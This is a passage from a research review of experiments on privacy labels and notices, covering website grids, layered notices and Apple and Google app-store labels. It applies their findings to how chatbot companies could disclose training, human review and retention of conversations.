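The average rating was 38 out of 100. It was about 4 points lower when nobody had told participants about the collection than when someone had asked for their consent in advance, 2 points lower when the conversations still contained identifying details, and 1 point lower when they were not anonymized. The rating did not differ detectably between hospitals and technology companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes.

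People may want to know who has their data and still find every recipient unacceptable. The descriptions were also hypothetical and detailed, so participants could easily have overlooked the recipient in some of them. Either way, information that people want on a label may not change how they judge a service.

### Wanting a label and understanding it

What people say about privacy may not match what they do. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 24% of participants said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use, but the researchers also cite a UK study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked through to a privacy policy. Some survey participants may have counted a help page or an app-store label as a policy. Of the 61 survey participants who knew they could opt out of training, only 15 had done so. Most participants were not very worried about training, perhaps because they thought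 of it as ordinary product improvement.

Asking for a label in an interview also doesn't show that a participant would understand it. Cao and colleagues asked participants to sketch interfaces, which may have led participants to think of interfaces as the solution. The researchers describe their results as untested preferences.

Privacy labels might falsely reassure users. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study said that reading a privacy policy had made her feel a little better, although she had not understood all of it and had quickly become bored. A short label could have the same effect on more people, because more of them would look at it. To find out, researchers have to show people the label, ask them what happens to their conversations, and check their answers against the facts.

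## Experiments comparing labels with full privacy policies

Researchers have run such tests since the late 2000s, mostly with notices for websites, phone apps and household devices. They randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different version of a notice and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in their scores probably comes from the notice. Much of this work comes from Lorrie Faith Cranor's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, so the people testing a label had often designed it.

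### The privacy grid

The label that Kelley and colleagues developed has ten rows, one for each kind of data a website might hold, such as contact information, purchases or location. According to Kelley's *Thesis Defense Slides* (2012), five columns cover ways of using the data, including marketing and telemarketing, and two cover sharing it with other companies or in public forums. Symbols in the cells show whether the company uses that data in that way and whether the customer has a choice. Someone who wants to know whether a shop might use their phone number for sales calls follows the contact information row to the telemarketing column.

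After a laboratory study, the team tested the grid on 764 people and reported the results in 2010. Kelley and colleagues summarize the work in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2021). The team recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $0.75 for about 15 minutes' work. Each participant saw one of five formats: the full grid, a shorter grid, a short text in standardized wording, an ordinary privacy policy, or a layered notice, which is a one-page summary with links to the full policy. The three standardized formats also came with definitions of privacy terms, which may explain part of their advantage.

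Participants could score up to 15 points. They could answer some questions from a single row or column, but harder ones required combining a row and a column or, in the text versions, two separate paragraphs. Participants also compared two companies' policies shown in the same format.

People who saw any of the three standardized formats answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw the full policy. They were also 26% to 32% faster than readers of the full policy and 22% faster than readers of the layered notice. Some participants said they enjoyed using the grid, but none said this about the full policy, which one described as "torture to read and understand".

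Readers still struggled with the harder questions. A chatbot label would raise many such questions, because a company may treat different kinds of data differently. In 2025, for example, Microsoft trained on Copilot users' chats by default but not on the files they uploaded. A reader who saw "training" on a label would still have to check which data it covered.

After answering questions about a single policy, participants in all five groups said they were confident they understood it, although those with the full policy had made more mistakes. If the researchers had only asked whether the notice was clear, they would have missed most of the difference between the formats.

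*The Nutrition Label Approach to Privacy Policies* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2016) points out that the short standardized text worked about as well as the grids. Kelley and colleagues concluded that the label succeeded because of its fixed order, fixed terms and definitions together, not because of the table. A chatbot label could therefore probably use short standard sentences, which fit on a phone screen more easily than a seven-column grid.

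### Layered notices

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, published a year earlier, had a less encouraging result. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested 749 people between August and December 2008, using the policies of six companies, including Disney, Microsoft and Walmart. They replaced the companies' names with "Acme" so that people's opinions of the brands would not affect their answers. Each participant read one document and answered questions about it with "yes", "no" or "the policy does not say", so someone guessing at random would have been right a third of the time.

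Some participants read a company's original policy, and others read a report from Privacy Finder, a tool that turned companies' machine-readable privacy codes into standardized bullet points. Three of the companies also had a layered notice. The table shows the average share of correct answers for each format, weighted by group size.

| Question | Original policy | Privacy Finder report | Layered notice |
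|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 56% | 75% | 47% |
| May the company share your email address with marketers? | 61% | 60% | 57% |
| May the company use your phone number for telemarketing? | 39% | 61% | 28% |

Only three companies had layered notices, so the averages could partly reflect differences between companies. But the telemarketing scores for those three companies alone were similar to the averages: 35% with the original policy, 67% with the Privacy Finder report and 28% with the layered notice.

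Almost everyone answered the cookie question correctly because the policies used the word "cookies", which readers could search for without knowing what a cookie was. For telemarketing, readers had to work out that a phrase such as "marketing purposes" covered sales calls, then combine it with a separate statement about phone numbers. Privacy Finder made this easier by requiring companies to state whether they used data for telemarketing. Some of its reports ran to nearly 2,000 words, and one was twice as long as the policy it described, so brevity can't explain its advantage.

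People who read the layered notices mostly stopped at the first page. One company's first page mentioned a web form without saying that customers could use it to leave the mailing list, and only 18% of its readers correctly answered the question about leaving the list. Another company put its full opt-out instructions on the first page, and 92% answered correctly. On telemarketing, people with layered notices did worse than chance, perhaps because many saw that the first page did not mention sales calls and assumed that the full policy did not either.

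The telemarketing result, however, depends on how the answers were marked. If a policy never mentions sales calls, either "no" or "does not say" could be correct. When McDonald and colleagues accepted both, the differences between formats on this question were no longer statistically significant. Results for the other questions were the same under either marking rule.

Layered notices also led people to overestimate their understanding. Participants rated them easier to understand than the other formats (4.8 out of 7 against 4.4) and finished faster, but made more mistakes. Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, reports that people did not know where to look in the summary or when they needed to open the full policy. European data protection authorities nevertheless endorsed layered notices in 2015, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. McDonald and colleagues' results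 are a reason not to put a chatbot label's exceptions, such as the rule about thumbs-up feedback, behind a link.

Standardized formats also gave companies some freedom of wording, which affected the scores. Two companies had identical practices, but 79% of readers answered the mailing-list question correctly from one company's Privacy Finder report and 51% from the other's. The more successful report had an extra opt-out link at the end, where readers were likely to notice it. McDonald and colleagues advised against regulating the format of privacy policies at that time, though they called the grid's early results encouraging. They asked supporters of new formats to test them rigorously before promoting them.

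### How much a label can leave out

Gluck, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested shorter privacy notices for wearable fitness trackers. They removed the practices that most people already expected, such as a step counter counting steps. Short notices did inform people, but removing the expected practices sometimes made participants less aware of them and did not help participants learn more about the practices that remained. Rewording the notices to stress good or bad consequences also made no difference. Shortening a notice beyond a certain point may therefore only remove information.

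A chatbot company that tried the same approach would also have to decide what users already know. The entry on deletion is one of those that users most need, but a designer might mistakenly drop it as common knowledge, because most of the UK users Malki and colleagues surveyed expected the company to erase deleted chats at once.

The shortest possible label is a symbol, such as the Cyber Trust Mark that the US government has been developing for internet-connected devices, which comes with a QR code linking to details online. In *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed labels for invented smart thermostats to 518 people who had bought internet-connected devices. One label had little more than the mark and the code, and two others printed increasing amounts of information on the package. Participants strongly preferred the two fuller labels, and most answered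 questions correctly when the information was printed on the package. Few scanned the code. A short explanation taught people what the code was for but did little to make them use it.

A bare mark has one advantage over a layered notice. In a small pilot, 20 of the 22 people who saw the simplest label correctly said they did not have enough information to tell which device protected data best. They knew something was missing, whereas readers of layered notices seem to have mistaken a summary for the whole policy. A chatbot label that omits retention or human review might prevent this mistake by stating the omission, for instance with the line "This label does not cover who can read your chats". None of these experiments tested such a line.

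British researchers have found less consistent benefits from simplification. *Improving Consumer Comprehension of Online Contractual Terms* describes six online experiments that the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a UK government unit, ran for the government in 2018. Some of them measured how well people understood privacy policies. The company's guide for businesses (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019) recommends presenting key terms as frequently asked questions, adding icons and giving information in short chunks at the right time. It lists summary tables, shorter terms and simpler language as techniques with mixed evidence. Contracts and privacy policies differ from labels in many ways, but most designers of privacy labels have something close to a summary table in mind.

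### Labels at the moment of choice

A label can also change what people choose. In an experiment published in 2011, Tsai and colleagues had people buy products through a shopping search engine that displayed a privacy rating beside each shop. The products included batteries and a sex toy, which most people would rather buy discreetly. Participants who saw the ratings tended to buy from shops with better privacy practices. McDonald and colleagues note that participants were willing to pay slightly more to do so.

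The ratings were simple icons, so buyers did not need to understand the shops' policies, only to trust that the researchers had rated the shops correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a visible rating can influence a purchase, but weak evidence that a descriptive label would. Waldman (2018) argues in *Privacy, Notice, and Design* that a policy that looks user-friendly can also lead people to accept poor terms.

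Kelley later tested a descriptive label in an app store. In the main experiment, 250 people recruited on Mechanical Turk chose one app from a pair in each of six categories. One app in each pair requested fewer permissions to use the phone's functions and data. Some participants saw a "Privacy Facts" checklist on each app's page, covering eight types of information plus advertising and analytics. The rest saw the usual Android store, with permissions on a separate screen. The table shows how many chose the app that requested fewer permissions.

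| Type of app | With the checklist | With the usual permissions screen |
|---|---|---|
| Word game | 61% | 40% |
| Calorie tracker | 73% | 57% |
| Twitter client | 52% | 26% |
| Document scanner | 61% | 72% |
| Streaming music, with one well-known brand | 28% | 18% |
| Flight tracker, with different star ratings | 36% | 39% |

If Kelley split the participants evenly, differences of less than about 12 percentage points could be due to chance. On that assumption, the checklist had a clear effect in the first three categories. In the last two, a brand name or a better star rating seems to have mattered more than privacy. Kelley does not explain why the result for the document scanner was in the opposite direction, though that difference could also be due to chance.

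In a smaller laboratory version, ten participants used the ordinary store. Four never opened the permissions screen while making six choices, and those who did spent only about three seconds there. The checklist probably had more influence partly because people could see it without opening anything. One participant said the checklist affected the choice only when it seemed to be "the only thing to distinguish between the two apps".

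Chatbots are rarely so evenly matched. People choose them for answer quality, price and brand, and a user who depends on one service for work is unlikely to switch because of a line about retention. The leading services also have very similar training policies, so a label might affect users' settings more than their choice of chatbot. Kelley's experiment did not test this, because participants never had to choose a setting.

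### An experiment that found almost nothing

Ben-Shahar and Chilton of the University of Chicago reported much less effect in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). According to their abstract on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog, they asked whether simpler notices inform people and stop them from behaving unwisely. One simplified notice followed the recommended "best practices" for clear presentation, and the other was a "warning label" that named only the few practices people would least expect. Participants saw a notice and then decided whether to share sensitive information about themselves.

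Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on how well people understood it or what they agreed to. Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, quote the two professors' suggestion that people may be "numb" to privacy notices of every kind. If so, the problem is getting people to look at a notice at all, which better wording cannot solve.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Tsai and colleagues found an effect and Ben-Shahar and Chilton did not. Tsai and colleagues' shoppers could respond to a poor rating by choosing another shop, at very little cost. Ben-Shahar and Chilton gave people one notice and one request, so someone who disliked the terms could only refuse or share less. Learning more about the terms was not much use to people who had already decided to take part.

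The shoppers were also spending money and giving real shops their details, while the survey participants were answering academics, whom they may have trusted regardless of the notice. The icon gave shoppers a ready-made judgement, whereas people have to read even a simplified notice. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. An experiment could separate them by showing the same chatbot label to two groups, one choosing between services and one already signed up to a single service.

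Someone comparing chatbots for the first time is in roughly the position of Tsai and colleagues' shoppers. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years and sees a label in an update is closer to Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants. Existing users like this are probably the much larger group by now.

### When nobody tells people to read

In the tests of the grid and the layered notices, participants had to answer questions with the document in front of them, so they had a reason to read it. McDonald and colleagues warn that their timings do not reflect normal behavior, because few people outside a study even skim a privacy policy. These experiments measure what a format lets a motivated reader do, so they provide little evidence about someone who wants to get past a notice and ask a chatbot about a rash.

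Pearman and colleagues tested that situation with a chatbot that a large US health insurer was developing to answer customers' questions about their coverage. The chatbot sent customers' data to Google Cloud, Google's service for storing and processing data. Its contract with the insurer barred Google Cloud from using the data for advertising, but HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, did not apply to Google Cloud in this case. Customers had to agree to this arrangement before they could use the chatbot.

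The insurer's original notice only hinted that some recipients were not subject to the same laws. The researchers wrote two simpler versions that said plainly, at the start, that Google Cloud was not subject to HIPAA. After interviewing 18 people, six for each version, they randomly assigned 761 others to one of the three versions. These participants went through the consent screens and answered questions about what they had agreed to. They then saw the notice again, were told to review it carefully, and answered again.

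On the first pass, people understood all three versions poorly. The redesigned notices improved understanding only after the careful second reading. The researchers would have concluded that the redesign was a success if they had tested only the second reading, and might have thought the new wording was useless if they had tested only the first.

Pearman and colleagues propose trying standardized notices, short quizzes, and conversational methods borrowed from medical research. A quiz would at least show whether someone had read the important part, but a company would need a good reason to make customers take one before using its product.

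Where a notice appears can also affect how much people remember. *Bolder Is Better* tested this with more than 2,000 people, who gave feedback on the usability of an invented fitness app without being told that the study was about privacy. The researchers then asked what they remembered about the app's data practices. The short notices appeared only after a click, on a screen of their own, or inside the screens people were already using, and described either privacy-friendly or intrusive practices. People remembered more when the notices were prominent, especially when the practices were risky. So people do not ignore all notices, or at least not short, prominent ones about risky practices.

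A notice can backfire even when it is placed where people will see it. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in another summary published by the Future of Privacy Forum, describe three experiments in which they changed how much control students had over publishing their answers, but not who could later see or use those answers. Students with more control over publication were more willing to reveal sensitive information, even though the risk from other people's access was the same. The researchers call this a control paradox.

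A chatbot label could have a similar effect if it listed a training switch, a delete button and a temporary mode without mentioning safety reviews or court orders. It could also have the opposite effect, since people in the more recent experiment on chatbot controls were less willing to use a chatbot that offered a training opt-out than one with a delete button. Researchers would have to measure how much users reveal after seeing a label, as well as what they know.

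### Finding a fact and applying it

The evidence that labels help is strongest for finding a stated fact. People found facts faster and more accurately with the grid and similar standardized formats than with full policies, and Chen and colleagues' fuller labels let most people answer questions from the package itself. When a document used the same word as the question, such as "cookies", people could answer correctly from almost any format.

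The gains were smaller when people had to combine facts or work out what a company's terms meant. In McDonald and colleagues' experiment, Privacy Finder raised scores on the telemarketing question by 22 percentage points, the largest gain on any question, yet nearly four in ten of its readers still answered it wrong. It gave no advantage on email sharing. Its reports stated that a site might share information with companies that had similar privacy policies, and readers had to infer that this could lead to marketing emails.

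The experiments provide very little evidence about whether people can apply a label to their own situation. Most of the questions were about "Acme" or another invented product. Pearman and colleagues came closer by asking people to imagine that they had a painful ankle and wanted to know what their insurance would cover. But no participant had to work out how a rule changed after something they had done.

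A question of this kind for a chatbot label might read: "You turned off training in March and clicked thumbs up on an answer in April. May the company train on the April chat?" OpenAI may do so. To get this right, a reader must find the opt-out entry, notice the exception for feedback and connect it to the click. A label could do well on every measure Kelley and colleagues used and still fail on this question, because it could correctly list the option to refuse training but omit the exception for feedback.

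These results are hard to combine into one estimate of how well labels work because Kelley and colleagues counted correct answers out of 15, Tsai and colleagues tracked purchases, and the *Bolder Is Better* experiment measured memory. Later researchers have also tended to test new designs instead of repeating the old comparisons, so the 2010 result on the grid still rests largely on one experiment by the grid's designers. However, their laboratory at Carnegie Mellon also produced the disappointing results on layered notices and on the insurer's chatbot, so it has not simply confirmed its own ideas.

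Almost all of these participants also used a format only once. McDonald and colleagues expected standardized notices to do better as people learned where to look, just as shoppers know where to find the calories on a packet. A 15-minute experiment cannot test this. Apple's label has been in its App Store for about six years, long enough for people to have become familiar with it.

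## How people read the labels in app stores

Apple and Google both require developers to complete a privacy label when they release or update an app. The labels give similar information but differ in layout and wording, so researchers can compare them to see which differences help readers.

### What the two labels contain

On an app's page, Apple sorts the data that the app collects into up to three boxes, leaving out any that would be empty. One box is headed "Data Used to Track You". The other two, "Data Linked to You" and "Data Not Linked to You", separate data that the developer ties to the user's identity from data that it does not. Each box lists broad categories, such as location or purchases. Tapping opens a longer version that groups most of the data by purpose, so the same item can appear several times. Apple's vocabulary includes 14 categories, 32 specific types of data and six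 purposes, according to *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels* (Keswani, Walker and colleagues, 2025).

Google's label, the Data Safety section, has one group for data the app shares with third parties and another for data it collects. When a group is long, the app's page shows only the first two categories and the number of others, as in "Location, Personal Info and 9 others". Google still shows empty groups, with a line such as "No data shared with third parties". The label also shows whether the app encrypts data in transit, whether users can ask for their data to be deleted and, for some apps, that an outside reviewer has checked the app's security. To find out why an app collects a type of data, users have to open the longer version of the label and tap on that type.

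Apple and Google use everyday words in special senses. Apple defines tracking as using data for targeted advertising across different companies' apps and sites, or passing it to a data broker, a business that trades in personal information. An app that uses someone's location to show them nearby shops is not tracking them in this sense. Apple counts data as "not linked" only if the developer has removed whatever ties it to a person and does not try to reconnect it. Google does not count data as "shared" if it is anonymized, if it goes to service providers, if users have explicitly agreed to share it, or if it is handed to governments in response to legal requests. It does not count data as "collected" if it stays on the phone.

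A chatbot company could follow these definitions and still mislead people. OpenAI, for example, sends some content to service providers for labeling. Under Google's definition, a company that did this could display "No data shared with third parties". Neither store's list of purposes includes model training, so a developer would have to put it under something like "Analytics" or "App functionality".

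The definitions may also make the same app look different in the two stores. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Juneja and colleagues, 2024) compared labels in August 2022 and found that the social network Tumblr had "no data shared" on its Android label but four categories of tracking data on its iPhone label. The researchers could not tell whether the definitions or a mistake by the company explained the difference.

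### Familiar words, unfamiliar meanings

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, interviewed 24 iPhone users about the labels of two food apps, DoorDash and Chipotle. All 24 misunderstood at least one term or could not explain it. One woman thought tracking meant recording how often she ordered and where she was. When she learned that it included sharing her data with other companies, she talked about deleting DoorDash.

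About half the participants wrongly assumed that the label covered everything the app collected. Apple lets developers leave out some data that they collect only occasionally and do not use for tracking or advertising. Most participants also believed that Apple had checked the label, despite a notice at the top that it had not. Only a few noticed the link to Apple's definitions.

Keswani and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are. They first asked 46 people to explain the terms on the label for their own type of phone. They then gave 383 people in the United States multiple-choice questions about 27 terms that the first group often got wrong. The table shows five of these terms.

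| Term | What the store means by it | Chose the right meaning | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Used to Track You (Apple) | Data used for targeted advertising or sold to data brokers | 41% | Any tracking online (37%) |
| Data Not Linked to You (Apple) | Data that cannot be tied back to a person | 49% | Any data that does not itself identify a person (32%) |
| Sensitive Info (Apple) | A fixed list that includes race, sexual orientation, religion and political opinion | 5% | It includes health and medical history (67%) |
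| Other Purposes (Apple) | Purposes that are not among Apple's named ones | 32% | Any purpose that the app's own label does not name (31%) |
| Developer Communications (Google) | News or notifications about the app or its developer | 30% | Improving the app (30%) |

The 5% figure for "Sensitive Info" reflects strict scoring, since people had to avoid every wrong example to be marked correct. Misunderstanding the category could still matter, because Apple lists health data separately. Someone who checked a therapy chatbot's label for "Sensitive Info" and did not find it could wrongly conclude that the company collected nothing about their health.

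Users understood Google's plainer terms better than Apple's. In the first group, at least two-thirds of Android users could define 40 of Google's 47 terms correctly or nearly so, while at least two-thirds of iPhone users could do this for only 21 of Apple's 41. But 21 of the 22 Android users expected apps to report data given to governments after a legal request, which Google does not require. Readers are probably less likely to look up a word that seems obvious, such as "shared", than one that puzzles them, such as "linked".

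Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with 12 Android and 12 iPhone users. Nine of the Android users explained "data shared" correctly, but only one iPhone user explained "Data Used to Track You" correctly. Apple's labels leave out empty boxes, which also confused people. Google Maps had no tracking box, yet 10 of the 12 iPhone users believed that it tracked them. Google's labels show why an app uses a type of data only after the user taps on that type. When asked which data Tumblr used for advertising or marketing, only two of the 12 Android users found the answer.

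### Apple's label as a grid

Some of these problems come from layout rather than vocabulary. Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable*, kept Apple's terms but rearranged the label as a grid, with a row for each category of data and a column for each purpose. A red square meant the app collected the data and linked it to the user, a blue square meant it collected the data without linking it, and a grey square meant it did not collect the data. Paler red and blue squares meant this was true of only some of the data in the category, and readers could expand the row to see which.

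The researchers randomly assigned 200 iPhone users to see either Apple's layout or the grid for the game Candy Crush and the payment app Venmo, then asked them 12 questions. Those with Apple's layout got 5.08 questions wrong on average and took about 55 seconds per question, while those with the grid got 2.68 wrong and took about 42 seconds. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers had designed the grid themselves.

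The grid helped most when the right answer was that the app did not do something. Fewer than 40% of the people with Apple's layout could tell that Venmo did not use location data for other companies' ads. About 90% answered the same question correctly for Candy Crush, which did use location data this way and listed it on the label. None of the 100 people with Apple's layout correctly identified all the data that Venmo used for analytics, because the entries were in two sections. A chatbot label could say when data is not used for a purpose, with a line such as "Advertising: not used", so that people don't have to notice a missing entry.

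The colors confused some readers. Fewer people answered the Candy Crush location question correctly with the grid than with Apple's layout, mostly because they did not expand the row behind the pale red square. The grid also did not help people understand the terms. Of the people with Apple's layout, 53% chose the right definition of "Data Used to Track You", compared with only 33% of those with the grid, perhaps because the grid shortened the term to "Tracking". Among grid users, 18 of the 28 who had tapped the icon beside that word for a definition were right, compared with 15 of the 72 who had not, though the people who tapped may have been more careful readers.

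Practice may also have helped people in the experiment. With either layout, people who saw Candy Crush second made fewer mistakes on it than people who saw it first. But even practiced readers may not notice their mistakes. People with Apple's layout got about two-fifths of the answers wrong, yet rated their confidence at 4.29 out of 5 on average.

### Labels on telehealth apps

In *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet for Android Telehealth App Users?*, Frik, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied confidence and accuracy together, in a setting where mistakes can be harmful. Telehealth apps let people find or attend remote appointments with doctors and therapists, and like chatbots, they receive details that people would not give to a shop.

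The researchers surveyed 855 Android users in the United States in May 2024. Each participant saw one of ten real apps, five from healthcare providers and five from independent developers. They first read the app's description in Google's store, then answered questions about what data the app collected, who received it, what the recipients did with it, how long it was kept and which laws applied. They also rated how confident they were that they understood the app's practices. Next, they read the full Data Safety section, with every entry already open, and answered the same questions again. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on each text.

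To find out who was right, Frik and colleagues used measurements by another team, which had run the apps on Android phones and recorded the data they sent. For each practice, they then calculated how often people failed to expect something that the app really did:

share missed = answers that left out a real practice ÷ answers about apps with that practice

The measurements covered the collection of most types of data and two kinds of outside recipient, advertisers and analytics companies. The researchers inferred a few purposes, such as analytics, from the same evidence.

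The label raised the share of people who rated their confidence as high from 21% to 45%, and cut the share who rated it as low from 49% to 17%. Their accuracy changed far less consistently.

| What the app did | Missed before the label | Missed after the label |
|---|---|---|
| Collected health information | 10% | 17% |
| Collected insurance information | 14% | 23% |
| Collected demographic details | 6% | 15% |
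| Collected data on how people used the app | 54% | 34% |
| Collected information about the phone | 47% | 32% |
| Used data for analytics | 40% | 22% |
| Gave data to outside analytics companies | 62% | 59% |
| Gave data to outside advertisers | 68% | 66% |

People learned about background data collection, which they could hardly have guessed from the app's description. They became less accurate about things they had mostly got right before, such as whether a medical app collects health information. Frik and colleagues suggest that some people confused "collected" with "shared", and that some labels were incomplete. The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, so people learned almost nothing from the label about which outside companies received their data.

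Even the improvements may be smaller than they appear. The share of people who ticked "all of the above" for the types of data collected rose from 17% to 26%, and anyone who ticks more boxes will miss fewer practices. The researchers could not count most of the cases where people ticked data the app did not collect, because they stopped measuring when an app asked for payment or a confirmed appointment, and it might have collected more data after that. No control group answered twice without seeing a label, so some of the extra confidence could have come from thinking about the questions a second time. Participants also had to spend time on an expanded label that most people would skim or skip, so an ordinary user would probably learn less.

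A label can make people more confident that an app protects them badly, so a rise in confidence doesn't necessarily mean false reassurance. Overall, the label made people slightly more wary. The share who thought the app protected privacy poorly rose from 8% to 22%, and 18% became less likely to use the app while 12% became more likely. But people who were more confident tended to think the app protected them better and to be more willing to use it. Some of those whose opinion of the app improved said they were relieved that it did not sell their data.

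Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) also found, in *I would not install an app with this label*, that labels mostly worry people. They showed 1,505 participants single entries from Apple's label for an invented note-taking or social media app. Only "Data Not Collected" consistently made people feel safer and more willing to install the app. No chatbot that runs on a company's servers could honestly use that entry. A single comforting line in a chatbot label is therefore more likely to reassure people falsely than the label as a whole.

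### What this means for sensitive conversations

The telehealth survey suggests that two lines on the label could have this effect. The first is about whether users can request deletion of their data. After reading the label, 60% of participants thought the company would keep their data until they asked for its deletion, up from 33%, and the share who expected it to keep the data indefinitely fell from 30% to 18%. Google's label doesn't include how long the company keeps data, so many people seem to have inferred this from the line about deletion requests. Frik and colleagues had no measurements of retention, so they could not say who was correct.

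On a chatbot label, the same inference would often be wrong. Someone who tells a chatbot about their depression and relies on a line such as "You can delete your chats" may not expect a company to keep flagged or reviewed copies, or to keep what a model has learned. The line would be true, but the label would need to state just as prominently what remains after deletion.

About 90% of participants thought that the recipients of their data had to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and reading the label did not change this. When Frik and colleagues asked about telehealth apps in general, 44% thought that HIPAA protected the data in all circumstances, and nobody suggested that this might depend on who provided the app, although that often decides it. The share who believed that the GDPR, the European Union's data law, protected them rose from 67% to 71% after they read the label,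 although the GDPR did not apply to them. The label did not mention any law, but its official-looking format may have made people think that it was backed by strict rules.

In a second survey, of 401 people, about 70% thought that telehealth apps had to get users' consent again when they changed their privacy policies. No US federal law explicitly requires this. People who think consent is required may also assume that a label they once read still applies until they agree to a change, even though chatbot companies often change their policies.

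Frik and colleagues recommend replacing broad categories with examples and reasons. For instance, a label could explain that the app uses people's location to find doctors near them, instead of just listing "Location" under "App functionality". They also recommend that the brief version of the label highlight unexpected recipients, such as advertisers and parent companies, and that app stores disclose whether HIPAA covers an app. These are sensible responses to people's mistakes, but the researchers did not test a redesigned label, so nobody knows how many of those mistakes it would prevent.

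### Policies, reviews and outside opinions

Designers could put other sources beside the label instead of rewriting it. Shiri, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Privacy Labels*, built a browser add-on that opened a panel when someone clicked an entry on Google's label for the messaging app Snapchat. Depending on the version, the panel showed a summary of the relevant part of the privacy policy, extracts from the policy, users' reviews that mentioned privacy, or ratings from ToS;DR, a volunteer project that grades companies' terms. Ten people tried all four versions.

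Participants found the summaries easiest to understand, but most did not trust them because ChatGPT had written the first drafts, even though the researchers had checked and corrected them. They trusted the extracts more, though these took longer to read. They found the reviews relatable, but one participant pointed out that nobody writes positive reviews of privacy policies. ToS;DR's color-coded warnings were quick to understand, and one person said that a lot of red would be enough to rule out an app. Others doubted the ratings because they did not know the project or who had contributed to it.

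Shiri and colleagues recruited the ten participants through personal connections and asked for their opinions without measuring understanding, so the study cannot show that any of these panels works. Most participants had never read a privacy policy, yet they considered policies, which companies write themselves, the most authoritative source. An independent rating of a chatbot might therefore be more reliable but still persuade fewer people until they had heard of the organization behind it.

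### Whether anyone looks

People in all these studies read the labels because researchers asked them to. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users in early 2022, Apple's label had been in the store for more than a year, but only a few of the participants had read one. Most had not known that labels existed, and some had scrolled past them. In a study by Lin and colleagues later that year, five of 12 iPhone users and one of 12 Android users remembered seeing a label. Before mentioning labels, the researchers asked participants where they would look for information about an app's use of data. Two iPhone users and no Android users named the label.

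By the end of the interviews, 23 of those 24 people said they would look at labels in future. Their answers probably reflect the hour they had just spent discussing labels more than what they later did. Most of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed already knew which app they wanted when they opened the store, and chose it for its usefulness, reviews and cost.

Timing is part of the problem. Android users once saw an app's permissions only after they had chosen to download it. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013) attribute the effect of their "Privacy Facts" checklist on people's choices to its clearer presentation and to its placement on the page where people were still deciding.

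Labels in an app store can only help people who are still deciding. In a talk about the research, Kelley and colleagues distinguished between apps that come with the phone, apps from a brand people already know, and apps people pick from the store to meet a need. People who download ChatGPT or Gemini mostly know the name already, so they are less likely to compare labels than someone looking for a flashlight app.

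A label could also appear after people download the app. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to notice and remember an Android app's label if they saw it then than if it was only in the store. This is compatible with Kelley and colleagues' result, because a label in the store can influence which app people choose, and one they see later can influence how they use it. For a chatbot, the later label may matter more, since most of the risk depends on what people type. A label inside the chatbot would also reach people who use it in a web browser.

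## Fitting chatbot practices into a short label

People can learn from a label only what its form has room for, however well an app places it. Apple and Google designed their forms before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbot developers have to put information about training, human review and retention wherever it fits best.

### Filling in the app stores' forms for a chatbot

On both forms, developers state which types of data an app collects and why. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*, the company's instructions for developers, classes text that people type into an open box as "Other User Content". Developers don't have to list everything people might write there, so a question to a chatbot about an antidepressant gets the same heading as a request for a recipe.

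On Google's label, chatbot conversations could go under "Other in-app messages", which includes chat content, or "Other user-generated content", which includes open-ended responses. The label also has a heading for health information, but Google asks developers to declare a second type of data only if they collect it on purpose, so a company with a general chatbot could reasonably leave health information out.

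The purposes fit less well. Google's form lists seven, and the closest to training is "Analytics", which covers learning how people use an app and making "future performance improvements". Three of Apple's six purposes could cover training. "Analytics" includes planning new features, "App Functionality" includes improving performance, and "Other Purposes" covers anything not listed elsewhere. Two companies that train on chats in the same way could therefore choose different purposes, and both choices would be defensible. "Other Purposes" is the most literal choice, but most of the people Keswani and colleagues tested misunderstood it.

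The purpose "App Functionality" would hide the most. A chatbot needs the user's text to reply, so its label would already list that purpose for chats. A company that counted training as App Functionality could start training on its customers' conversations without changing the label.

A reader also could not tell from Google's or Apple's label that a person might see the conversation. Human review of chats to investigate abuse would come under Google's "Fraud prevention, security, and compliance" or Apple's "App Functionality", and both entries also cover automatic checks.

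The table applies the stores' definitions to the chatbot practices described earlier. A company might interpret the definitions differently on its own label.

| What the company does with a chat | Closest entry on Google's label | Closest entry on Apple's label |
|---|---|---|
| Stores what the user typed | "Other in-app messages" or "Other user-generated content" | "Other User Content" |
| Trains models on it | "Analytics" | "Analytics", "App Functionality" or "Other Purposes" |
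| Has staff read it to improve answers | "Analytics" | "Analytics" or "App Functionality" |
| Has staff read it to investigate abuse | "Fraud prevention, security, and compliance" | "App Functionality" |
| Sends it to contractors for labeling | None, if they follow the company's instructions | None |
| Uses it to choose another business's ad | "Advertising or marketing" | "Third-Party Advertising" |
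| Keeps it for a set period | None | None |
| Lets the user refuse training | None | None, apart from an optional link |

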